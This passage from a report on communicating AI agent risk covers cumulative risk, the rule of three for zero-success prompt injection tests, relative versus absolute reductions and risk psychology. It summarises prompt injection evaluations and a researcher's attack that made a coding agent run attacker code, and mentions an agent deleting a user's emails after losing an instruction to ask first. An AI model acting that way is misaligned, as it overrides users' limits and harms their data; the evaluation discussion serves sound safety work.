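Researchers often report that people underestimate how risk accumulates. This is true on average, but Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrative visualizations* that the average may combine many people who severely underestimate a cumulative risk with others who slightly overestimate it.

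Doyle's 1997 studies, which McCloy and colleagues describe in detail, show where both mistakes come from. In one problem, a house had a 0.5% chance of damage from a natural hazard each year, and participants estimated the chance of damage at least once over periods from a month to 50 years. About 16% of participants failed to see that the chance must keep rising with time, as did 28% in a problem about contraceptive failure. No one who tried to calculate an answer used the correct method. The most common error was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, which gives 25% over 50 years instead of the correct 22%. With higher yearly risks, some participants got totals above 100%.

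For a rare harm, a user can multiply the chance per task by the number of tasks and get nearly the right chance that it happens at least once. If each task carries a 0.001% chance of harm and she runs 2,500 tasks a year, multiplying gives 2.5%, which is correct to one decimal place. Assuming that the chance stays at 0.001% however often she uses the agent is a much worse mistake, because it makes her yearly estimate about 2,500 times too low.

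McCloy and colleagues tested whether wording questions differently could help people work out cumulative risk. They gave 37 people, mostly students in Dublin, problems such as a fruit that makes 20% of eaters ill, and asked how many of 1,000 people would still be well after one, two and three portions. Some participants were asked about the whole 1,000 each time. The rest were asked only about those who were still well, so the correct answers were 800 after the first portion, then 640 of those 800, then 512 of those 640. This second group gave 22.0 correct answers out of 24 on average, compared with 15.4 for the first. Whether the problems used percentages or frequencies made no reliable difference.

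Users can't easily work out how a small risk per task adds up over 2,500 tasks, so someone has to calculate the total risk for them. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, make this argument for pilots, who have to judge how close a storm will come while they fly. They built a display that showed the chance that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at any point in the next 45 minutes. In a simplified flight task, participants relied on this number and made better decisions than with weather radar alone. However, they received training and feedback on the tool, which few agent users would get.

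### Seat belts

The best-known attempt to change behaviour with a cumulative figure was about driving. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978), published when few American motorists wore seat belts, estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A person who takes 800 trips a year for 50 years takes 40,000 in total, which by the formula gives about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

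People may ignore any chance below a certain level, however bad the outcome. In one experiment, participants ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against several hazards for $500 each. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which was enough to lose the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Stating the risk of driving over a lifetime might lift it above the level that people ignore.

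Slovic and colleagues showed 79 people, mostly students, the risks of car travel either per trip or over a lifetime. Of the 41 who saw the risks per trip, four (about 10%) expected to change their use of seat belts. Of those who saw the lifetime risks, 39% expected to wear seat belts more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

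The study can't show how much of this came from the numbers, because the group that saw the risks per trip also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the other group read that they were "quite important". The study also measured only what people expected to do.

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, ran a larger test that looked at what people did. They randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Most groups received a television or radio message saying that one in three people would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving, and one of these groups heard it repeatedly for a month. Other groups received a seat belt message without the statistic, a message about drunk driving, or no message.

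A month later, 87% of those who had received the message remembered the statistic well enough to pick "one in three" from a list, as did 97% of those who had heard it repeatedly. People also reported wearing seat belts more often: 17% of the groups that received the lifetime message and 31% of the group that heard it repeatedly, compared with 6% of those who got no message.

But a parking attendant was secretly recording who wore a seat belt. Over the month, observed use rose from 14.4% to 28.5%, with the largest increase, from 5.9% to 30.3%, in the group that received no message. Schwalm and Slovic suggest that participants may have noticed the attendant, or that filling in a questionnaire about driving may have made them think about the risk. Under either explanation, the increase can't be attributed to the lifetime figure.

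By 1985, Slovic was calling the messages "one more flop" and supporting laws that required seat belts, according to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985). Allman reports that seat belt use did not increase, but the 1982 report found that it did, though not because of the messages.

There is better evidence that cumulative figures affect choices with money at stake. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people chose between a small certain loss, like an insurance premium, and a small chance of a much larger one. People chose protection more often when they saw the chance of at least one loss over a longer period. The effect was just as large when they decided repeatedly and saw what happened each time. This matters for agents because users repeatedly decide whether to rely on them,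 and may learn from many uneventful tasks to ignore a printed warning.

The two sets of results may differ because people in the experiments saw the figure as they chose, whereas drivers had to remember it weeks later and fasten their belts on every trip. Changing an agent's permissions is more like the experiments, because a user can do it once, on the screen that shows the figure, and the protection stays in place.

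### Why people may distrust the total

A user who reads "0.1% per task" and then "92% per year" may think one of the figures must be wrong. Fansher and colleagues suggest that people distrust cumulative figures because the totals seem implausible, and they tested several ways to present such figures.

In an experiment the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, Americans were told that if 4% of a community had COVID-19, there was a 40% chance that a dinner for ten would include someone infected. One group saw only a bar chart of the result. Another saw seven screens that explained it step by step. A third read an emotional story about someone who caught the disease at a family dinner, and a fourth saw the chart with part of the story. The analysis covered the 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their household.

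People who saw the chart alone gave higher estimates of the risk afterwards, but their reported concern fell by about five points on a 100-point scale. None of the other groups became less concerned. The step-by-step explanation made no detectable difference to people's holiday plans. A second study in 2022, about an imaginary disease, found no drop in concern, so showing only the total may not reliably reduce it. People in that study who saw the explanation rated their understanding about 12 points higher, and their trust about nine points higher, than those who saw only a picture of the result.

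Some distrust would have been reasonable, because the total was wrong. Fansher and colleagues' 40% is 4% multiplied by ten. If the guests' infections are independent, the formula gives about 34%. The chance is probably lower still if some of the guests live together and infect one another. Developers have good reason to explain a yearly figure step by step, because this also makes such mistakes easier to find.

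Interactive tools can correct people's risk estimates one at a time. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports on 11,169 users of a website that showed the chance of at least one infected person being at events of different sizes in their area. In a quiz, users tended to overestimate this chance for events of 20 people and underestimate it for events of 100 and 1,000. After seeing the correct answers, they reported being less willing, on average, to attend events.

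Sinclair and colleagues present this as a public health success, but it looks less successful if the goal is calibration. People who had underestimated the risk became less willing to attend, as they should have. Those whose estimates had been about right also became less willing, though to a lesser extent, and those who had overestimated the risk did not become more willing. The website seems to have made people more cautious whether or not they needed to be. It also recorded only what users said they would do, and those users had chosen to visit it.

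On that website, risk accumulated over people at one event rather than over time, but the formula is the same, and someone buying agents for a company has to consider both. If each of the company's 2,000 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious leak through an agent, and the leaks are independent, the company has an 86% chance of at least one leak in a year. If the agents share weaknesses, the chance of at least one leak is lower, but more agents may leak at once.

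### Choosing the period

The obvious objection to cumulative figures is that a long enough period makes any risk look alarming. At about 2,500 tasks a year, an agent with a 0.001% chance of failure per task has a 2.5% chance of failing at least once within a year and a 22% chance within ten. A critic could quote the ten-year figure and a salesperson the per-task rate, and both would be accurate. Researchers who developed cumulative messages often wanted a particular result. Schwalm and Slovic, for example, said they were trying to get people to wear seat belts.

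The objection is right that no period is neutral, but neither is the rate per task, which is the cumulative risk for n = 1. The sensible choice is the period the user is deciding about. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 26%, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to buy the house.

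The period over which an agent's risk is reported should depend on the permission the user grants. A user who lets the agent use her card for one booking needs the risk for that booking. If she connects her inbox and never looks at the setting again, the permission covers months or years of tasks, so a monthly or yearly figure is more useful. Ten years is too long in either case, because developers replace their models within months and attackers change their methods. Even a yearly figure only describes what would happen if today's rate continued.

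The number of tasks used to calculate the risk also needs to match how often the person uses the agent. At a failure rate of 0.1% per task, someone who gives her agent two tasks a week has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a year, not 92%. The product could use her own task count from last month rather than an average, as Parmar and Thomas's display used the pilot's own route.

Developers should report benefits over the same period as risks. If the agent saves three minutes per task, it saves 125 hours over 2,500 tasks. If the 2.5 expected failures take half an hour each to fix, they take up a little over an hour in total. Both totals grow with the number of tasks, so choosing a longer period doesn't favor either side. The comparison is misleading when a developer sets the hours saved in a year beside the risk of a single task, or when a critic sets a year's risk beside the time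 saved on a single task. But a user may reasonably refuse to risk a leaked medical record, however much time the agent saves.

A per-task figure can help a user decide whether to check a particular task, and a yearly figure can help them decide whether to leave a permission switched on, so it is useful to give both. Users may still be swayed more by the larger number. When Slovic and colleagues showed everyone both seat belt statements, 80% found the lifetime one more convincing, though each statement came with its own argument. A plainer version for an agent might read: "About 1 in 1,000 tasks goes wrong. At your current 50 tasks a week, that is about two or three a year."

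## Zero results, margins of error and comparisons between products

When no attacks succeed in a test, the attack success rate may still be above zero. The result shows only that the rate is probably below some limit for attacks like those tested, and that limit depends on the number of attempts. One product may also do better than another in a test because of luck or the testers' choice of attacks.

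### The rule of three

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a 1% success rate.

Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that would produce a zero only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three:

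95% upper limit after no successes in n independent trials ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 3%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had no successful attacks in the browser test with safeguards, so the rule gives an upper limit of 2.7% of the 110 scenarios. Each scenario had ten attempts, and counting all 1,100 gives a limit of about 0.3% of attempts. This is too low because attempts within a scenario are not independent. Without the safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread over about 26. The right limit for attempts is between 0.3% and 2.7%, and 2.7% is the cautious choice.

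Readers can easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Suppose one product lets through none of 50 attacks and another lets through two. Someone who compares the first product's upper limit (6%) with the second's observed rate (4%) will wrongly prefer the second, whose upper limit is about 12%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several such limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic. A user who multiplies the upper limits for meeting an attack, for its success and for the resulting harm will get a figure much higher than a 95% limit on the overall risk.

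*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that a limit chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends being candid and using everything already known about the risk. For the browser test, that includes the ten scenarios in which attacks succeeded without safeguards. With safeguards, attacks failed in all ten and succeeded in no new ones. If the safeguards made no difference, the chance that all ten changes would be improvements would be about 1 in 1,000. The zero is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards helped against these attacks, though it can't show that they stop every attack.

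### The auto mode test and a new attack

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of auto mode, which has an automated check rather than the user approve the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

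A chart that an Anthropic employee shared gave the result for Opus 5 as 0.00%. The two decimal places suggest a rate below 0.005%. By the rule of three, it would take about 60,000 independent attempts without a success to support that figure. With no successes, 720 attempts support an upper limit of about 0.4%, and 72 scenarios support one of about 4%.

The evaluation also can't show that auto mode reduced the attack success rate. Without it, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode had no effect, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes would occur in the runs without it.

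One person at Anthropic was less guarded, joking that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", according to the software developer Simon Willison. The trifecta is the combination of abilities that makes data theft possible. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it had been defeated.

Nineteen days after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which describes a new attack that got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code 60% to 80% of the time. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tested three variants five times each, so each variant succeeded three or four times.

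Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they rule out a rate of 0.4% for this attack, because at that rate five runs would produce three or more successes less than one time in a million.

Both results can be right because they describe different attacks. The commissioned test used attacks tuned to Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, while Rehberger built his for the current product. Running the original attacks ten times as often, with all 7,200 attempts failing, would have lowered the rule-of-three limit to 0.04% but would not have exposed the weakness Rehberger found.

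Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of times, and it shrinks with more attempts. The rule of three doesn't cover the uncertainty about untested attacks, and repeating the same attacks doesn't reduce it. Testers can reduce it only by trying different attacks, preferably ones devised by people trying hard to break the current product.

Like the zero, the 60% to 80% figure needs careful interpretation, because it is the success rate of one finished attack by a skilled specialist, and most malicious web pages are probably much less effective. The Next Web quotes Rehberger as calling his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He says Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and relied on a best-effort check that doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate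 risk, but only near the end, long after reporting the zero.

### When a gap between products is noise

In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times in 2,800 against Opus 5. A critic could accurately write that they hijacked Opus 5 two and a half times as often, but this is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more vulnerable. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. All five successes against Opus 5 also came from one scenario, which weakens the evidence further. To tell rates of 0.07% and 0.18% apart reliably, testers would need roughly 17,000 independent attempts on each model.

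Larger rates can have wide margins of error too. The earlier version of the attacking program succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 with its added safeguards in 18 of 40 coding scenarios, or 45%. If the 40 scenarios are a fair sample of some wider set, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. In the same test, 2.05% of 8,000 attempts succeeded. The margin on that rate is much wider than the 0.3 points that 8,000 independent attempts would give, because the successes were concentrated in those 18 scenarios. For predicting how the agent would do in a new situation, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts.

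Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model. In a mode that automatically reviews actions, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded. The difference between 42 and zero is probably real. But each scenario was run ten times, so the 42 successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, and a difference between five and zero would be much less convincing. A buyer comparing the products would therefore also want to know the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

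She would also want to know what the evaluation left out, because the margin of error doesn't account for it. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own software, so the result doesn't include protections built into the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### A 78% cut or a drop of 7 points

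Safeguards cut the success rate of the earlier coding attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. A developer can call this a relative reduction of 78% or an absolute reduction of about 7 percentage points. The table gives both figures for several safeguards. Most rows show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row shows the share of artificial attacks that auto mode's check missed before and after Anthropic improved it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted these attacks into records of real coding work in a pilot.

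| Safeguard and test | Before | After | Relative cut | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% | 7.2 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% | 69% | 13.2 |
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% | 0% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Auto mode's check, before and after improvement | 12% | 7% | 42% | 5 |

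The largest relative cut, 100%, is also the smallest absolute drop, and it is the one that could easily be due to chance. The first two rows show almost the same relative cut, but the rate after the cut in the second row is higher than the rate before the cut in the first.

Even the absolute drop doesn't measure how much a user benefits, because it applies only to attacks that reach her agent. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard that stopped 78% of attacks that would otherwise succeed would prevent 39 harms per 100,000 tasks for the inbox agent and less than one for the browsing agent.

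Relative figures can also hide which cases were counted. Anthropic reports that serious unintended harm was more than twice as common in sessions with manual approval as in auto mode sessions, but the rates, 6.3% and 2.4%, cover only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Without knowing how many sessions get flagged, a user can't work out how much harm she would avoid by using auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

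Relative figures are more persuasive than absolute ones. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily statin pill for $50 a month. Everyone received the same facts in one of six forms. The risk of heart disease over ten years was 6% without the drug, and the drug cut it by 30%, to about 4.2%. Of those who saw the relative figure, 74% chose the statins, compared with 51% to 56% for each of the five absolute forms.

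Before seeing any numbers, participants rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. In every group, people who cared more about avoiding heart disease were more likely to choose statins. But the relative figure raised the share choosing statins by about 20 percentage points whatever people's priorities, even among those who had relatively little to gain by their own standards. The participants were volunteers making a hypothetical choice, and most were highly educated, so the size of the effect could differ among an agent's users.

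The trial is one of many with this result. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Making Numbers Meaningful project of health studies on differences between two probabilities, found strong evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective and make people more willing to take it. Of the 17 findings on willingness, 14 showed the effect and three showed no significant difference. Some of the 14 came from studies that gave the relative figure alongside other statistics, so a developer can't assume that giving both relative and absolute figures removes the effect.

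The companion review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), found weak evidence that relative figures help people pick the most effective of several treatments. This works when every option starts from the same risk. It can fail for safeguards tested against different attacks, since a 78% cut from a 9% attack success rate prevents fewer successful attacks than a 50% cut from 40%. The review also found weak evidence that people calculate the absolute difference more accurately from the rates before and after than from a relative cut, and strong evidence that rates per 100 make such calculations easier than percentages or "1 in X".

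Even experts can mistake a relative reduction in risk for an absolute one. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* gave dentists a scenario in which 4% of untreated patients lost several teeth, and treatment cut that risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. The treatments would spare one or two patients in 100, but many dentists thought they would spare 25 or 50. Slightly more dentists understood the benefit when it was given in absolute numbers, though most still got it wrong. A company buyer who reads that a safeguard "stops 78% of attacks" could likewise conclude that it will protect 78 of every 100 employees. Writing "Successful attacks fell from 9 in 100 to 2 in 100" makes that mistake less likely, although the dentists' results suggest that some readers would still misunderstand.

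### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Developers who worry that a margin of error will make a rate look unreliable can draw on experiments on news and public health, which suggest that a range reduces trust only slightly, and less than a vague warning does. The reviews by Benda and colleagues don't address this question because none of the studies they included tested ways of showing uncertainty.

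van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The sentence also slightly lowered trust in the report's writers, but that result did not recur in a second experiment.

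*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version, run in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect how people saw its source. Saying only that the number was uncertain made both the number and its source seem less trustworthy. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had similarly little effect on trust whether the statistic was a current estimate or a forecast. The forecast result is useful for agents because users read past test results mainly as forecasts of what will happen to them.

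Averages can hide opposite reactions to a range. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, between 25% and 49% of people in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

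Readers should trust a very uncertain number less than a precise one, so if they trust both equally, they may not have taken in the range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, with no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. If that is right, users may react similarly to "0%, and probably below 0.3%" and "0%, and probably below 3%", although the second limit is ten times higher. A developer could help by explaining what the limit means in practice, for example that up to 3 in 100 such situations might still be vulnerable.

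### Attacks that nobody has tried

Testers can calculate a range for sampling error, but not for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Communicators usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats. The possibility of a new attack is mostly indirect uncertainty, and these experiments tested only the direct kind.

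The caveat "the real risk may be higher" resembles the vague sentences that lowered trust. Lower trust can be appropriate, because a user who reads 0.00% and then learns that new attacks may succeed should trust the zero less as a guide to her own safety. But the wording is so vague that she can't tell whether the developer means a trivial correction or a rate that could go from zero to 80%.

A more specific caveat would be "No attack succeeded in this test. The attacks were designed for an older model, and new ones may work much better." It could also include what happened after the test, since Rehberger's result shows how far a zero can be from the success rate of a new attack. One case can't show how often this happens, but a developer could keep a record of earlier tests with results near zero and count how many preceded a successful new attack within, say, six months. This would be a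 form of the prior information that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using. It would let the developer estimate part of the unknown risk as a rate, although attackers' methods could still change faster than the record.

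## Feelings, vivid incidents and personal experience

Two people can read the same attack success rate and judge the risk differently if one likes the agent and the other has just read about an agent deleting someone's inbox. A third may ignore the rate after using the agent for months without trouble.

### The affect heuristic

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people tended to judge high-risk activities as low in benefit, and the reverse. This is odd because dangerous technologies that remain in use should tend to be useful, since those that are both dangerous and useless usually get banned. The study linked the pattern to people's overall opinion of an activity. If they liked it, they saw low risks and high benefits.

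Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic and tested it in two experiments.

In one study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, alcohol and pesticides. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time for anything but a gut reaction. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 in this hurried group, compared with −0.12 among students who could take as long as they liked. (At −1, the people who saw the most benefit would always see the least risk, and at 0 the two ratings would be unrelated.) For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 in the hurried group and 0.07 in the other. Groups this small give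 very imprecise figures for any one item, but the hurried group had the more negative correlation for 19 of the 23 items.

In the other experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts covered only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits.

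Responses varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The affect heuristic is therefore a poor guide to how any one person will react.

### A larger replication

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each kind of text changed people's ratings of the quality it didn't mention.

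| What people read about | Rating for the other quality | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results fit the affect heuristic. In the fourth, reading about a technology's low benefits did not make it seem riskier, although the heuristic predicts that it would. The Oregon data contain the same exception for nuclear power and food preservatives.

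Efendic and colleagues also report correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.74 in the original study. Each comes from 12 data points, one for every combination of text and technology. Correlations this strong show that the average pattern is regular, but they don't show that the effect on each person is large. The changes of about half a point to one point are a better guide to the size of that effect.

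Neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. Someone who reads that nuclear power supplies much of a country's electricity might instead reason that anything so widely used must be fairly safe. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may also take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

A clear risk figure could correct the effect if people are guessing at a risk they know nothing about, but they may discount the figure if they are going by their feelings. The experiments can't settle this, because the texts about benefits didn't include a risk figure.

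### Why a useful agent may seem safer

Suppose a user reads on a product page that an agent will clear her inbox and save her 125 hours a year. If people react to agents as they do to nuclear power, she may think a leak is less likely, even though the attack success rate hasn't changed. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't include AI agents.

Saving 125 hours is a good reason to accept a risk, but not to think the risk is smaller. She might have some grounds for thinking so if the agent is useful because its model is more capable and makes fewer mistakes. But agents are often more useful because they have more permissions. An agent that can send email and pay for flights saves more time than one that only drafts replies, and it can also do more damage. The affect heuristic would then lead her to lower her estimate of the risk when she should raise it.

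The largest change in the replication was in the benefit ratings of people who read about high risks. Users who read a developer's frank description of prompt injection may therefore think the agent less useful as well as more dangerous. But a critic who shows that an agent saves little time may not make it seem any riskier.

Ancker and colleagues report weak evidence, from two findings, that people worry more about a drug's side effects when they read about its benefits before the side effects rather than after.

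Being in a hurry could also affect how users judge risk. A user who wants to get on with a task may spend only a few seconds on a permission screen, much like the Australian students who had five seconds per rating. She might judge the risk more carefully if she read about it when she wasn't busy, though the evidence is one small experiment on other technologies.

### Adding a story to a rate

A story about one bad outcome can make that outcome seem more likely, even to readers who are also given the rate. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as moderate. In three findings, stories about harm raised its perceived probability, and in a fourth they had no effect. The evidence that stories affect what people intend to do is also moderate; two findings support it and two do not. None of the studies of perceived probability measured whether the stories made people more worried.

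Trevena and colleagues describe a vaccination study in which stories made side effects seem less likely but more severe. Highly emotional stories changed the perceived risk more than unemotional ones did, but more detail made no difference.

*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who already have the statistics ignore a story that adds nothing to them, as they ideally would. Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections were 87.3% effective against chronic headaches among 1,000 patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued. Her story added no information, because she had no side effects and the 87.3% already accounted for her result.

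Across four experiments, including one on real reproductive health treatments, negative stories still consistently affected whether people thought a treatment worked, whether they would try it, and whether they would give it to a child or support its use in children.

Unlike Jamie's, a news story about an agent may contain information that the published rate leaves out. When OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's emails, the incident showed that an agent could lose an instruction to ask before acting. A reader who hadn't known this could reasonably become more cautious. But the incident isn't evidence of how often agents delete inboxes, because nobody reports the days when an agent sorts the mail correctly.

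### The case for concrete examples

Readers can't tell from a failure rate alone what they are risking. An "unintended outcome" in 3% of tasks could mean an unwanted $31 delivery of eggs or the loss of 200 emails. To make an informed choice, a user also needs to know how bad a failure would be, and she can't know that unless she can picture it.

Fansher and colleagues note that stories are easier to understand than statistics and may be easier to remember. Successful campaigns against texting while driving often use stories about crashes rather than crash rates. But Fansher and colleagues also cite research in which people were less likely to notice flawed conclusions in science news when the report included an anecdote. People also tend to stop reacting to such stories after hearing several.

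The choice of examples also affects decisions. In one study that Trevena and colleagues describe, people who read mostly negative testimonials about surgery were less likely to choose it than people who read an equal number of positive and negative ones. In another, 58% of people who read no testimonials chose bypass surgery, a higher share than in any other group.

An agent's most newsworthy failure is probably not typical. If 99 failures in 100 are minor, such as an email put in the wrong folder, and one is a leak, describing only the leak will make the overall failure rate look far too alarming, but leaving it out will hide the failure users most need to know about. Describing both kinds, with a rate for each, would show readers how severe each one is without suggesting that they are equally common.

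### When the outcome is frightening

People may pay less attention to probability when an outcome frightens them. In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) gave 143 psychology students in Barcelona two medical scenarios. In one, 4 in 100 women over 50 had breast cancer, and the students said how strongly they would recommend a mammogram to a friend or relative. In the other, 20 in 100 women over 40 had high blood pressure, and the students said how strongly they would recommend a low-salt diet.

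The students correctly rated high blood pressure as more likely, but they recommended the mammogram much more strongly, averaging 7.34 on an eight-point scale, against 5.60 for the diet. Their recommendations for high blood pressure were best explained by how severe they thought the condition was and how likely they thought a woman on a salty diet was to have it. For cancer, the best explanation included severity and worry but not estimated probability.

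This is weaker evidence of probability neglect than it seems. Nearly everyone strongly recommended the mammogram, so there was little variation for probability to explain. A single scan is also easier to recommend than a permanent change of diet. And it is reasonable to take more precautions against a deadlier disease. To show neglect, researchers would need to change the probability and find that people's choices stayed the same.

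Colomé and colleagues cite experiments that come closer to this test, in which people chose differently when the possible outcomes were drug side effects than when they were equivalent amounts of money. The experimenters concluded that emotion had focused people's attention on the outcomes and led them to neglect the probabilities.

If users react to a leaked medical record in this way, cutting the chance of a leak from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 might hardly change their willingness to connect an inbox. Presenting the risk more clearly might not help either. In the Barcelona study, grids of human figures were easier to understand than written frequencies but had no effect on what the students recommended.

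### Reading about a risk and living with it

People who read about a rare event often choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) illustrates this gap with a choice between losing 3 units of money for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2, slightly worse than the certain loss.

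Most people who read these odds accept the certain loss. In the experience version, people see two buttons and aren't told the odds. They click each one as often as they like to see the outcomes, then choose one for real, and most choose the gamble.

In a meta-analysis of such experiments, the gap between the two groups' choices averaged 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe, and 7 points when both were risky. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the gap averaged 13.3 points.

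*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people typically try each option five to ten times, so they may never see a rare event. This explains part of the gap, but the gap remains when experimenters make sure that everyone sees the event exactly as often as its probability predicts.

Nie and colleagues suggest that people also remember probabilities differently depending on whether they learned them from experience or read them. In their experiments, students who had learned a probability from experience estimated it more accurately as a count than as a percentage, while students who had read it did at least as well with percentages. Someone who has used an agent may therefore remember its failure rate better as "two bad bookings out of 40" than as "5%".

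Some readers probably give a small chance of failure too much weight, while others treat it as zero. In Slovic and colleagues' farm experiment, only a third of people insured against the rarest and worst loss. The experiments by Nie and colleagues counted anything up to 25% as a small probability, and many agent rates are far lower. It is therefore hard to predict which mistake a reader will make about the rarest failures.

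### The first hundred tasks

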